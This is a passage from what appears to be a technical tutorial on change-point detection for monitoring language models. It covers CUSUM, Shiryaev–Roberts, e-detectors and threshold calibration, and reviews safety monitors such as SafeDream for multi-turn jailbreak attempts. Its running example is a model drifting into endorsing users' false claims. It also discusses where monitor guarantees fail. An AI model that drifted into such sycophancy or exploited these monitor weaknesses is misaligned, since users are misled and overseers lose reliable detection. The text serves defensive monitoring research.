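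A moving average can raise an alarm after several moderate scores, even if none of them would raise one alone. An average of ten scores varies less than a single score, so the analyst can set a lower limit for it without causing more false alarms. The main drawback is the fixed window. A short window contains too little evidence to detect small shifts, while a long one dilutes a recent shift with normal turns.

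### Page–Hinkley

The Page–Hinkley test adds up how far each score exceeds its expected value plus a tolerance $\delta$, and compares the total with its lowest value so far:

$$m_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t}(S_i - \hat\mu_i - \delta), \qquad \text{alarm when } m_t - \min_{0 \le j \le t} m_j \ge \lambda,$$

with $m_0 = 0$. Subtracting the running minimum has the same effect as resetting at zero. If the mean is fixed at 0.2 and $\delta$ is 0.239, this is CUSUM for a rise from 0.2 to 0.7, on a scale 2.23 times smaller. A CUSUM threshold of 4 corresponds to $\lambda = 1.79$, and both alarms come at turn 16.

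Many implementations instead set $\hat\mu_i$ to the mean of all scores so far, so the analyst doesn't need to know the baseline. But after a change, the mean includes the new scores and moves toward their level. In the invented transcript, it rises from 0.18 at turn 11 to 0.45 at turn 20. With the same limit, the alarm comes at turn 18 instead of 16, and with the limit that corresponds to a CUSUM threshold of 5, there is no alarm.

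### When the new rate is unknown

An analyst rarely knows the rate after a change in advance. The generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) tries every possible starting turn and uses the best-fitting new rate for each:

$$G_t = \max_{1 \le k \le t}\; \max_{p \ge 0.2}\; \sum_{i=k}^{t} \ln\frac{f_p(S_i)}{f_{0.2}(S_i)}.$$

At turn 16 of the invented transcript, the best fit is a rate of 0.8 over the last five turns, and the statistic is 4.16. With thresholds of 2.5, 4 and 5, the alarms come at turns 13, 16 and 17, the same turns as with CUSUM.

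However, the GLR reacts more strongly to chance runs. Three endorsements in a row bring it to at least 4.83, because a rate of 1 fits them perfectly, while the same run adds only 3.76 to CUSUM. The GLR therefore needs a higher threshold for the same protection against false alarms. It also has no simple recursion, so it must be computed from the whole history. This is a burden for a sensor that runs for months, but not for a 20-turn chat.

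Veeravalli and Banerjee cite Lorden's proof that the GLR's delay approaches the best possible for each new rate, even though the detector doesn't know that rate, but again only as false alarms become very rare. They also describe a simpler design, which runs ordinary CUSUM for the possible change that is hardest to detect. This design can do much better than the GLR when false alarms needn't be very rare. For endorsements, the analyst would choose the smallest rise worth detecting and set the new rate to match.

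### Shiryaev–Roberts

CUSUM keeps only the most likely starting turn. The Shiryaev–Roberts detector adds up the likelihood ratios for all of them, using the recursion

$$R_t = (1 + R_{t-1})\,\frac{f_1(S_t)}{f_0(S_t)}, \qquad R_0 = 0.$$

$R_t$ is $1 + R_{t-1}$ multiplied by 3.5 if the reply at turn $t$ is an endorsement, and by 0.375 otherwise. In the invented transcript, $R_t$ is 1.35 at turn 11, 32.3 at turn 13, 47.2 at turn 15 and 168.7 at turn 16.

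While nothing has changed, the expected value of the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic $R_t$ is $t$, so a threshold of $B$ gives an average time to a false alarm of at least $B$ turns. CUSUM with a threshold of $b$ guarantees an average of at least $e^b$ turns. When both methods are set to guarantee 148 turns ($b = 5$ for CUSUM), CUSUM alarms at turn 17 and Shiryaev–Roberts at turn 16. This doesn't show that Shiryaev–Roberts is better, because the guarantees are only lower bounds and the methods' actual average times to a false alarm can differ.

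Shiryaev–Roberts minimizes the average delay in detecting a change that comes long after monitoring began, according to Veeravalli and Banerjee. That criterion suits a system that runs for months better than it suits a single short conversation. In practice, the two detectors usually behave alike.

### Bayesian online change-point detection

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, track a probability for every possible run length $r_t$, the number of turns since the last change. The analyst first chooses a hazard $h$, the prior probability of a change after any given turn. If changes come every 20 turns on average, $h$ is 0.05. After each score, every run either continues or ends:

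$$P(r_t = r+1,\, S_{1:t}) = P(r_{t-1} = r,\, S_{1:t-1})\;\pi_t^{(r)}\,(1-h),$$

$$P(r_t = 0,\, S_{1:t}) = \sum_r P(r_{t-1} = r,\, S_{1:t-1})\;\pi_t^{(r)}\,h.$$

Here $\pi_t^{(r)}$ is the probability of the score just observed, given a run of length $r$. Dividing the results by their total turns them into probabilities.

For binary scores, a common choice is the beta-Bernoulli model. If every rate is equally likely at the start of a run, then a run with $s$ endorsements in $r$ turns predicts another endorsement with probability $(s+1)/(r+2)$. The first four updates for the invented transcript are:

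| After turn | Score | $r=0$ | $r=1$ | $r=2$ | $r=3$ | $r=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 | | | |
| 2 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.91 | | |
| 3 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.89 | |
| 4 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.76 |

Before turn 4, the probability of an endorsement was 1/5 if the run of three correct replies continued and 1/2 if a new run began. The endorsement therefore moves some probability to the shorter runs.

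With a constant hazard, the column for $r=0$ always equals the hazard, because a run length of zero means that a change happens right after the current turn, and the scores so far carry no information about that. An alarm based on this probability would sound either at once or never. The analyst needs another quantity, such as the probability that there has been no change since turn 1. In the invented transcript, this is 68% after turn 10, 42% after turn 13, 19% after turn 17 and 15% after turn 20.

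Much of the decline in the probability of "no change" comes from the hazard. Even without any scores, a hazard of 0.05 per turn leaves only a 36% chance of no change in 20 turns. A low probability of "no change" therefore doesn't guarantee a low false alarm rate. *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes* (Ross, 2026) makes the same point about Bayesian alarms in general and sets the threshold by simulating series without a shift.

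### Four kinds of change

The detectors differ most when the change isn't the abrupt, permanent one they were tuned for:

| Detector | Small sustained shift | One extreme turn | Gradual change | Return to normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving average | Needs a long window | Diluted by the window | Lags by about half a window | Forgets after one window |
| CUSUM | Misses shifts well below the tuned size | Can alarm on its own | Starts to climb late | Falls slowly |
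| Page–Hinkley, running mean | Fades as the mean catches up | Can alarm on its own | Mean follows the drift | Mean stays too high for a while |
| GLR | Adapts to the size, but slowly | Reacts most strongly | Fits the recent average | Falls slowly |
| Shiryaev–Roberts | Like CUSUM | Like CUSUM | Like CUSUM | Like CUSUM |
| Bayesian run length | Needs long runs | Suggests a new run, then another | Splits the drift into short runs | Starts a new run |

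A CUSUM tuned for a rate of 0.7 climbs on average only if the new rate exceeds 0.44. If the rate rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the average increment is still slightly negative, and any alarm depends on a chance run of positive scores. Tuning the CUSUM for 0.4 makes the average increment positive, but it is only 0.105 per turn, so a threshold of 4 implies a delay of about 38 turns. The GLR can't extract more evidence from each turn. No detector will reliably find such a small shift in a 20-turn conversation with one binary score per turn.

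For graded scores, a single outlier can trigger an alarm. If a CUSUM is tuned for a rise of one standard deviation and has a threshold of 4, a score five standard deviations above the baseline adds 4.5 and raises an alarm immediately. The same score raises a five-turn moving average by only one standard deviation, less than its usual alarm limit of 1.34. If single odd replies don't matter, the analyst can cap the amount that one turn adds, as binary scores already do.

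CUSUM takes longer to detect a gradual change because the early part of the rise adds little to the sum. If the endorsement rate climbs steadily from 0.2 to 0.7 over 20 turns, the average increment becomes positive only after about ten turns. By the same rough approximation as before, a threshold of 4 gives an alarm around turn 22, compared with turn 7 if the rate jumps to 0.7 at the start.

The sum stays above zero for some time after behavior returns to normal. In the invented transcript, it is 6.81 after turn 20. If the endorsement rate then went back to 0.2, the sum would take about 13 turns to return to zero. This delay matters if the conversation continues after an alarm, because an operator who has responded to the alarm needs to know whether the response worked. Xie lists human review, a fallback system and suspending a feature as possible responses.

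Ross therefore uses the probability that the process is in its normal state now, whether or not it left that state earlier. The normal state stays fixed, so the process can return to it. In Adams and MacKay's model, by contrast, each run has its own rate, unrelated to earlier ones, so a return to normal is just another change. A hidden Markov model can compute Ross's probability.

*Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* argues that minimizing average delay may be the wrong goal for short episodes, because an alarm raised after the episode ends may come too late to help.

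### SafeDream

Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, apply CUSUM to conversations in which a user tries to obtain harmful answers over several turns. Before each reply, their system reads the internal activations of the monitored model, Qwen2.5-7B. A small network turns them into a risk score $r_t$ between 0 and 1, which the system converts to log-odds and accumulates:

$$\Lambda_t = \ln\frac{r_t}{1-r_t}, \qquad G_t = \max(0,\; G_{t-1} + \Lambda_t - \kappa).$$

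The system raises an alarm when the sum $G_t$ reaches a threshold. If $G_t$ is below the threshold but no longer small, the system simulates the next three turns eight times with user messages drawn from attacks and eight times with messages drawn from harmless conversations. If $G_t$ ends up much higher in the simulated attacks than in the harmless simulations, the system raises the alarm early.

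The researchers measured detection lead, the number of turns between the alarm and the model's first harmful reply. This isn't the opposite of detection delay, because nobody labeled the turn at which behavior began to change. A reply counted as harmful if at least two of three classifiers flagged it. GPT-4o wrote a harmless conversation on the same topic as each attack, so that the detector couldn't rely on topic alone. The results on three datasets were:

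| Dataset | Conversations | Average lead in turns | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGuard-Train | about 30,000 | 1.11 | 7.9% |
| SafeDialBench | about 4,000 | 1.20 | 6.6% |
| SafeMTData | about 1,700 | 1.06 | 8.0% |

Among the competing methods, TARS, a safety-trained version of the model, had the longest lead, at 0.31 to 0.55 turns, with false alarm rates of 4.2% to 5.9%. SafeDream warned earlier but raised more false alarms. SafeDream's lead depends heavily on what counts as a harmful reply. On XGuard-Train, when one classifier's flag was enough to count a reply as harmful, the alarm came 1.53 turns too late on average.

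The harmless conversations were also unusually clean, because the researchers regenerated any in which one of the three classifiers flagged a reply. Real users who ask borderline questions might set off more false alarms.

Removing CUSUM from the system raised the false alarm rate on XGuard-Train from 7.9% to 13.8%, while the lead grew from 1.11 to 1.49 turns. Accumulating evidence therefore reduces false alarms but delays detection, as expected. Removing the look-ahead step cut the lead to 0.53 turns but raised the false alarm rate to 10.2%, which is harder to interpret. With the same risk scores and thresholds, the look-ahead can only add alarms, so something else must have differed between the two versions. It may have been the risk scores, since the simulated futures also help train the network that produces them.

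### The missing downward drift

Yan and colleagues justify their rule with Moustakides' proof, which covers a different rule. They define $\kappa$ as the average log-odds in harmless conversations. Subtracting it makes the average increment before a change exactly zero, whereas in standard CUSUM the average is negative. They expect the sum to stay near zero in harmless conversations, but it will only if the log-odds barely vary.

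If $r_t$ were a calibrated probability that a turn comes from the shifted regime, and half of the training turns came from that regime, its log-odds would be the log-likelihood ratio, and the correct $\kappa$ to subtract would be zero. With the rates of the invented transcript, the log-odds would average −0.534 before a change, and subtracting that average instead would remove the downward drift.

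*Sequential change-point detection* (2022) describes CUSUM as a random walk that restarts each time it falls to zero. The drift matters because it affects how likely the walk is to reach the threshold $b$ before the next restart when nothing has changed. In standard CUSUM, this probability is at most $e^{-b}$, so a false alarm takes at least $e^b$ turns on average. Without drift, the probability is roughly proportional to $1/b$ and the average number of turns between restarts is roughly proportional to $b$, so the average time to a false alarm grows only as $b^2$.

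Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, give an approximation for normally distributed scores that covers both cases. With a threshold of $H$ standard deviations, and $K$ standard deviations subtracted from each score beyond its normal mean, the average time to a false alarm is

$$\frac{e^{2Kc} - 2Kc - 1}{2K^2} \;\text{ if } K > 0, \qquad c^2 \;\text{ if } K = 0, \qquad \text{where } c = H + 1.166.$$

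Doubling the threshold from 4 to 8 raises the average time to a false alarm from about 340 turns to 19,000 when $K = 0.5$, but only from 27 turns to 84 when $K = 0$.

In the invented example, removing the drift changes the increments to 1.787 and −0.447, and with a threshold of 4 the alarm comes at turn 13 instead of turn 16. But if the endorsement rate stays at 0.2, the rule without drift raises a false alarm in about 6% of five-turn conversations and nearly half of 20-turn ones. Its disadvantage is clearest in long transcripts. For standard CUSUM to average at least 1,000 turns before a false alarm, a threshold of at most 6.9 is enough, and the delay is about 12 turns. Without drift, the threshold must be about 28, and the delay is about 25 turns.

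Conversations in XGuard-Train average about five turns, so the missing downward drift had little time to cause false alarms. The measured false alarm rates are valid for conversations of that length, but not for an agent that runs for hundreds of steps. The paper calls $\kappa$ a "tolerance" and doesn't report its value, so the experiments may have used a value above the average for harmless conversations. Setting $\kappa$ halfway between the averages for harmless and attack conversations would restore the downward drift.

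*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) applies a similar rule to single prompts. It standardizes a model's uncertainty about each token and sums the results, subtracting nothing further in the main experiments. If ordinary text averages zero on that scale, the sum has no downward drift either. Adding an offset that pushes the sum upward improved detection for all six models tested. The researchers tuned the threshold on prompts of limited length, where a detector without drift can still work well.

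*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) accumulates log-likelihood ratios to detect when a model's step-by-step reasoning moves from uncertainty to confidence. The running total drifts downward before that shift if the two fitted distributions are close to the true ones.

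## Choosing thresholds and limiting false alarms

To interpret a CUSUM threshold of 4, an analyst needs to know how often ordinary conversations cross it and how many of the resulting alarms are worth reading.

### Four ways to count errors

The *per-turn error* is the probability that a single turn triggers an alarm although nothing has changed. The false alarm rate counts whole conversations instead, and it can be much higher. Suppose an analyst tests each turn separately with a per-turn error of 5%. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 turns is

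$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64.$$

If the tests are independent and every turn has the same false alarm probability, keeping the chance of a false alarm in a 20-turn transcript at 5% requires a per-turn probability of about 0.26%. At that per-turn probability, a 100-turn transcript has a 23% chance of a false alarm, so a transcript's false alarm rate is only meaningful for a given length. Another measure is the average run length, the mean number of turns until the first false alarm. It equals one divided by the per-turn probability, or 20 turns when that probability is 5%.

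A reviewer who opens an alarm wants to know how likely it is that behavior really changed. If a share $\pi$ of conversations contain a shift, the power is $\beta$ and the false alarm rate is $\alpha$, then the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi\beta}{\pi\beta + (1-\pi)\alpha}.$$

Take a million conversations, of which 0.5% contain a shift, and a detector with 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate:

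| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| No shift | 49,750 | 945,250 |

Only 7.4% of the alarms are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.4% with no loss of power. It is often easier to run a second, more intensive check on each alarm. If that check confirms 90% of the correct alarms and 5% of the false ones, 59% of the remaining alarms are correct. This only works if the second check makes different mistakes from the first.

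### What an average run length leaves open

A CUSUM threshold of 4 guarantees an average run length of at least $e^4 \approx 55$ turns, if turns are independent and the analyst knows the normal rate. This average doesn't guarantee that false alarms are rare in a conversation of 20 turns.

In *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026), Ramdas calls average run length "only a mean constraint". It allows false alarms to cluster at the start, because a few very late alarms can offset many early ones. Ramdas gives an example in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026), where the alarm comes at turn 1 with probability one half and otherwise at turn 7. The average run length is 4 turns, yet half of all conversations have a false alarm at the first turn.

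A designer might deliberately make false alarms more likely at the first observation to catch shifts that are present from the start. Ramdas compares two detectors with an average run length of 100. The first has a 1% chance of a false alarm at every observation. The second has a 10% chance at the first observation and about 0.9% afterwards. If a shift of one standard deviation is present from the start, the second detector catches it at the first observation 39% of the time, compared with 9% for the first. This may be worthwhile for a factory sensor that starts once, but a conversation monitor restarts with every conversation, so it would raise a false alarm on the first turn of one in ten ordinary conversations.

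Ramdas therefore also requires that the chance of a false alarm by turn $n$ be at most $n/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the guaranteed average number of turns before a false alarm. CUSUM meets this requirement. With a threshold of 4, $\gamma$ is about 55, so the chance of a false alarm within 20 turns is at most 37%, which is still a weak guarantee.

The actual rate is much lower. For the CUSUM designed to detect a rise in the endorsement rate from 0.2 to 0.7, an exact calculation gives an average run length of about 230 turns and a false alarm rate of 7% over 20 turns. A threshold of 5 lowers the false alarm rate to 3%. These figures assume independent turns and a normal endorsement rate of exactly 0.2. An analyst who doubts either assumption should measure the false alarm rate on real conversations.

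### A threshold from unshifted conversations

A detector raises a false alarm if its highest value in an unshifted conversation exceeds the threshold. The analyst therefore needs only one number from each conversation, its maximum:

1. Collect conversations without a shift that resemble those to be monitored, and that played no part in designing the detector.
2. Run the detector to the end of each one, ignoring any threshold, and record its highest value.
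3. Sort these maxima and set the threshold near the top of the list.
4. Fix the threshold before looking at new conversations.

How near the top depends on the guarantee. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, use one that holds with high confidence. Suppose the analyst wants a false alarm rate of at most $\alpha$ and accepts a probability $\delta$ that an unlucky calibration sample will produce a threshold that is too low. Among $n$ sorted maxima, the threshold is the $k$th smallest, where $k$ is the smallest number for which

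$$P\left(\text{Binomial}(n, 1-\alpha) \ge k\right) \le \delta.$$

If $n$ is too small, even the highest maximum doesn't satisfy this condition, and the detector can never raise an alarm. The minimum is

$$n \ge \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

For 95% confidence, the minimum is 59 unshifted conversations for a false alarm rate of 5%, and 299 for a rate of 1%. The 0.4% rate from the example with a million conversations would require 748. According to *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), such minimums were known in an older branch of statistics, Neyman–Pearson classification, before anyone monitored language models.

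*Conformal risk control* gives a weaker guarantee. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, describe it as control on average over possible calibration samples. If $\hat R$ is the share of calibration conversations that would trigger an alarm, the analyst picks the most sensitive threshold for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The extra $1/(n+1)$ treats the next conversation as if it were a false alarm. The two methods compare as follows for a limit of 5%, assuming no ties among the maxima:

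| Unshifted conversations | Threshold at 95% confidence | Average false alarm rate | Threshold with conformal risk control | Average false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | Highest maximum | 1.7% | 3rd highest | 5.0% |
| 93 | 2nd highest | 2.1% | 4th highest | 4.3% |
| 1,000 | 39th highest | 3.9% | 50th highest | 5.0% |

With 59 calibration conversations, conformal risk control has a 43% chance of producing a threshold whose true false alarm rate is above 5%. The high-confidence method avoids this risk by setting a stricter threshold, which reduces power. The difference between the two methods shrinks as the calibration set grows, so 59 conversations is a minimum and several hundred is a better target.

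If a few conversations in the calibration set contain shifts, their high maxima push the threshold up, so the detector misses more shifts but doesn't raise more false alarms.

### Thresholds without calibration data

An *e-process* gives a false alarm guarantee without a calibration set, if the analyst can describe normal behavior well enough. It is a running score that can't be negative and whose expected value is at most 1 whenever one stops, as long as nothing has changed. The usual picture is a gambler who starts with \$1 and bets on each turn's score, at odds that are fair or worse if behavior hasn't shifted. Ville's inequality limits the chance that the gambler ever gets rich:

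$$P\left(E_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t\right) \le \alpha.$$

The chance of ever reaching \$20 is at most 5%, however long the conversation lasts.

Likelihood ratios provide suitable bets. In the endorsement example, each endorsement multiplies the gambler's money by 3.5 and every other reply multiplies it by 0.375. When the endorsement rate is 0.2, the expected multiplier is 1. But on the invented transcript, a single gambler who starts at turn 1 has less than half a cent left after ten normal turns, and the run of endorsements afterwards brings the total to only \$1.63.

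Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this problem by adding a new gambler with \$1 at every turn. The gambler who starts just after the change has lost nothing on the earlier turns. Adding up everyone's money gives the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, and taking the richest gambler's money gives CUSUM on an exponential scale. While nothing has changed, the expected total is at most the number of dollars put in, one per turn. An *e-detector* is any nonnegative score $M$ with this property at every stopping time $\tau$:

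$$\mathbb{E}[M_\tau] \le \mathbb{E}[\tau].$$

If the alarm comes when $M$ reaches $b$, then $M$ is at least $b$ at that moment, so the expected number of turns before a false alarm is at least $b$.

This argument requires only that the expected multiplier be at most 1 given everything that has happened so far, so the turns don't have to be independent and the baseline doesn't have to be constant. In the endorsement example, the normal chance of an endorsement may vary from turn to turn but must never exceed 0.2. For graded scores between 0 and 1 with a normal mean of at most $\mu_0$, the analyst can use the multiplier $1 + \lambda(S_t - \mu_0)$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and $1/\mu_0$, without assuming any particular distribution.

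Shin and colleagues demonstrated the approach on the point differences of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. They assumed only that no difference exceeded 80 points and that the team's average was at most −1 before any improvement. The detector was guaranteed to run for an average of at least 1,000 games before a false alarm. It raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

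An e-detector can also limit the chance of any false alarm if the gamblers' starting stakes add up to at most \$1. For a conversation of at most 20 turns, each new gambler can start with 5 cents, and the alarm comes when the gamblers' total reaches \$20. This is the same as raising the alarm when the ordinary Shiryaev–Roberts statistic reaches 400, which happens at turn 17 of the invented transcript. CUSUM with the same guarantee needs a threshold of 5.99 and raises its alarm at turn 18. If the conversation has no maximum length, the starting stakes have to shrink over time, so a later change typically takes longer to detect.

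A CUSUM threshold of 5.99 is stricter than a 5% limit on false alarms requires, because the actual false alarm rate is already 3% at a threshold of 5. Calibrating on real conversations could allow a lower threshold that still meets the limit.

### E-valuator

Sadhuka and colleagues applied both ideas to AI agents. At each step, a verifier (a model that scores an agent's progress) estimated whether the agent would succeed, and their method, e-valuator, had to decide as early as possible whether the final answer would be wrong. It uses the ratio

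$$M_t = \frac{p_{\text{wrong}}(S_1,\dots,S_t)}{p_{\text{right}}(S_1,\dots,S_t)},$$

which measures how much better the scores so far fit runs that end in a wrong answer than runs that end in a right one. If the two densities were known, this would be an e-process, and an alarm at $1/\alpha$ would limit false alarms to $\alpha$. In fact the researchers had to estimate the ratio, so they trained a separate logistic regression for each step on half of the calibration data. They then set the threshold from the maxima of successful runs in the other half.

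The tests covered six datasets of mathematics and general questions. The three agents were Aviary and OctoTools, which use software tools, and Claude Sonnet 4, which reasoned step by step. In the main experiments, a fifth of each dataset served for calibration, and the researchers repeated everything on 50 random splits. E-valuator stayed within the chosen false alarm limit on all six datasets, and no other method that did so had more power. These are the results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, with a limit of 40%:

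| Method | False alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier score, alarm below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold from Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier score, calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

A limit of 40% is far too loose for most monitoring, so the table is better for comparing methods than for predicting how a deployed monitor would perform. The last method stayed well below its limit, which can happen when a verifier gives many runs the same lowest score.

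E-valuator was also faster in most tests. With a limit of 30% on MATH, a set of competition problems, it needed an average of 5.5 steps for runs that ended in a wrong answer. Every other method needed at least 6.8. Stopping the flagged runs saved 16% of the tokens but lowered accuracy from 57% to 49%.

With a randomized version of the threshold from Ville's inequality, which is more lenient at the last step, the false alarm rate exceeded its limit on four of the six datasets. Sadhuka and colleagues attribute this to errors in the estimated ratios.

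Their paper also explains why well-calibrated probabilities don't solve the problem. Suppose a verifier gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the rest a 50% chance, and both figures are accurate. If an analyst flags every run with a chance below 1%, the false alarm rate is about 50%, rather than the roughly 1% the analyst might expect, because about half of all successful runs come from the group with the low score.

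### One fixed threshold

Schirmer and colleagues asked whether using the ratio helps enough to justify the extra work. Their monitor raises an alarm the first time a safety score falls below a threshold that is the same at every step. They set the threshold using either conformal risk control or a high-confidence bound, and compared the monitor with two versions of e-valuator that used the same scores.

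The first test used MATH solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral 7B, which solved 26%. The fixed threshold had roughly as much power as the version of e-valuator with a calibrated threshold. It also flagged wrong solutions after about half of their steps, well before either version of e-valuator did. However, each method's delay is an average over only the wrong solutions it caught, so a method that also catches difficult cases late will look slower. This may explain part of the gap.

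The second test concerned harmful content. On FineHarm, a set of single replies, the safety score came from a model trained on the same kind of data, and power was close to 1. On red-teaming conversations, in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers from a model, the score came from Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier. All the monitors stayed within their false alarm limits there, but power was below 0.8. No threshold can make up for a score that barely separates safe conversations from harmful ones. *PrefixGuard* (2026) evaluates early warnings about agents by their lead time, recall and actual false alarms. According to *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, *PrefixGuard* makes the related point that a score can rank runs well and still give few useful first alerts at a low false alarm rate.

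The same thing happened when Schirmer and colleagues replaced the mathematics verifier with the probabilities that Mistral assigned to its own words. These probabilities require no extra computation, but at a false alarm rate of about 30%, power fell from over 0.9 to about 0.5.

The two papers partly disagree about whether a fixed threshold is enough, and the quality of the scores may explain why. E-valuator with a calibrated threshold had the most power on the red-teaming conversations, where the scores were weak, while the fixed threshold had the most power on FineHarm, where the scores were strong. Combining evidence from several turns plausibly helps most when each turn provides little. For a new behavior, an analyst could start with a fixed threshold and switch to a detector that accumulates evidence across turns only if that detector catches more shifts at the same false alarm rate.

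### Predicting a bad ending

Both papers test whether a whole run will end badly, not whether behavior changed at some turn. On MATH, many of e-valuator's alarms came right after the agent's first action, when there was no earlier behavior to change from. In these studies, flagging a model that gives harmful answers from its first reply counts as a successful detection, although the model's score series has no change point. If a model's behavior shifts for five turns and then recovers, an alarm would count as false as long as the final result was acceptable. The reported power therefore doesn't measure how well these monitors would detect a behavioral regime change.

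The threshold procedure works for any running score, so an analyst can replace successful runs with unshifted conversations and the density ratio with CUSUM. The false alarm guarantee then applies to conversations without a shift. To measure power, the analyst needs conversations in which the turn of the change is known.

Some studies test methods for detecting when behavior changes. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) assumes that an agent's run is healthy up to an unknown step and then goes wrong. It fits its detector only to healthy runs and sets the threshold to keep false alarms within a fixed limit. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) looks for the point within a single reply where a model starts to make things up. At the same false alarm rate, a CUSUM with learned increments took 11 to 13 tokens to detect this, counting only the cases it caught,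 compared with 31 for a simpler method that scored each token separately.

### What breaks the guarantees

A calibrated threshold is most likely to fail because current conversations differ from the ones used for calibration. For example, the CUSUM with a threshold of 4 has a false alarm rate of 7% when the normal endorsement rate is 0.2 and conversations last 20 turns. If users start making subtler false claims and the normal endorsement rate rises to 0.3, the false alarm rate rises to 26%. If conversations instead last 40 turns, it rises to about 15%. Analysts should therefore repeat the calibration when the model, the users or the typical conversation length changes.

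Dependence between turns can cause even larger errors in a threshold that comes from a formula. If neighboring scores have a correlation of 0.57, as in the refusal data from Simhi and colleagues, the expected multiplier right after an endorsement is 2.4 instead of 1, so neither Ville's inequality nor the e-detector guarantee applies. The false alarm rate over 20 turns rises from 7% to more than a third. A threshold based on the maxima of real conversations doesn't have this problem, since those maxima reflect the dependence within each conversation. But the conversations must be independent of each other, and 59 conversations with the same three users contain much less information than 59 with different users.

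Estimated densities cause a similar failure. In experiments by Schirmer and colleagues, the version of e-valuator that relies on Ville's inequality exceeded its false alarm limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions, and these are the limits an analyst is most likely to want. Calibrating the threshold on separate data protects against false alarms caused by bad estimates, but bad estimates still reduce power.

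Finally, an analyst can undo a guarantee by tuning the detector after seeing the calibration results. If someone calibrates ten detectors, each with 95% confidence, the chance that at least one has too low a threshold can be as high as 50%. Choosing the detector that catches the most shifts then favors those with thresholds that are too low. *Learn then Bet* (2026) takes false alarms into account while training its monitor, but uses a separate calibration set to control them. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* locks the threshold and then checks whether it still works on other data. A team can compare many detectors and keep the guarantee by choosing the winner on one set of conversations and calibrating it on another.

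### Choosing a threshold from the costs

The endorsement example shows how to weigh the cost of extra reviews against the cost of missed or late alarms. Suppose conversations have 20 turns and any shift comes after turn 10, when the CUSUM sum is at zero:

| Threshold | False alarm rate | Power | Average number of shifted turns before the alarm or the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 49% | 99% | 3.4 |
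| 4 | 7% | 88% | 6.3 |
| 5 | 3% | 78% | 7.0 |

The last column includes the turn of the alarm. It accounts for both delays and misses, since a missed shift exposes the user to all ten shifted turns.

In a million conversations with 5,000 shifts, lowering the threshold from 5 to 4 adds about 40,000 reviews and prevents about 3,900 shifted turns, or roughly 10 reviews per turn prevented. Lowering it from 4 to 2.5 adds 29 reviews for each additional turn prevented. For an organization that considers one shifted turn as bad as 20 reviews, 4 is the best of the three thresholds. If it considers a shifted turn less bad than about two reviews, even a threshold of 5 isn't worthwhile.

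This calculation treats every shifted turn as equally harmful. For a model that might help with something dangerous, missing one conversation can be worse than reviewing many, so it makes more sense to limit misses directly. To do this, Schirmer and colleagues calibrated on unsafe runs instead of safe ones and chose the strictest threshold that kept missed detections within a limit. Misses stayed within the limit, but low limits led to frequent false alarms, especially for Claude Haiku 4.5, whose solutions were mostly correct. This approach also needs enough examples of real shifts, which may be hard to find.

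The best threshold also depends on how common shifts are. If 5% of conversations contained one instead of 0.5%, lowering the threshold from 5 to 4 would require about one review, rather than ten, for each shifted turn prevented. An analyst who doesn't know this share can estimate it by having people read a random sample of conversations, including ones that raised no alarm.

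## Modeling behavior as hidden states

Unlike CUSUM, a hidden Markov model allows for a return to normal behavior. It describes a conversation as moving between a few unobserved regimes, called states. Each state produces its own pattern of scores, which the analyst uses to infer the states.

### The parts of the model

Let $Z_t$ be the state at turn $t$, numbered from 1 to $K$. The model has three parts:

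- The initial distribution, $\pi_k = P(Z_1 = k)$, gives the probability of starting in each state.
- The transition matrix, $A_{ij} = P(Z_{t+1} = j \mid Z_t = i)$, gives the probability of moving from one state to another after each turn.
- The score distributions, $f_k(S_t)$, give the probability of each score in each state.

The next state depends only on the current state, and each score depends only on the state at that turn. The states summarize the scores, so fitting them doesn't locate anything inside the language model.

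### Filtering

For the invented transcript, suppose that the model endorses false claims at a rate of 0.2 in the normal state and 0.7 in the shifted state. It has a 0.95 chance of staying in its current state after each turn and a 0.05 chance of starting in the shifted one. The forward filter computes $p_t$, the probability that the model is in the shifted state at turn $t$, given the scores up to that turn. It first allows for a switch,

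$$\tilde p_t = 0.95\,p_{t-1} + 0.05\,(1-p_{t-1}),$$

and then applies Bayes' rule to the new score:

$$p_t = \frac{\tilde p_t\, f_{\text{shifted}}(S_t)}{\tilde p_t\, f_{\text{shifted}}(S_t) + (1-\tilde p_t)\, f_{\text{normal}}(S_t)}.$$

After turn 12, the probability is 0.30. Allowing for a switch raises it to 0.32. Turn 13 is an endorsement, so the new probability is $0.32 \times 0.7$ divided by $0.32 \times 0.7 + 0.68 \times 0.2$, or 0.62. The second half of the transcript gives:

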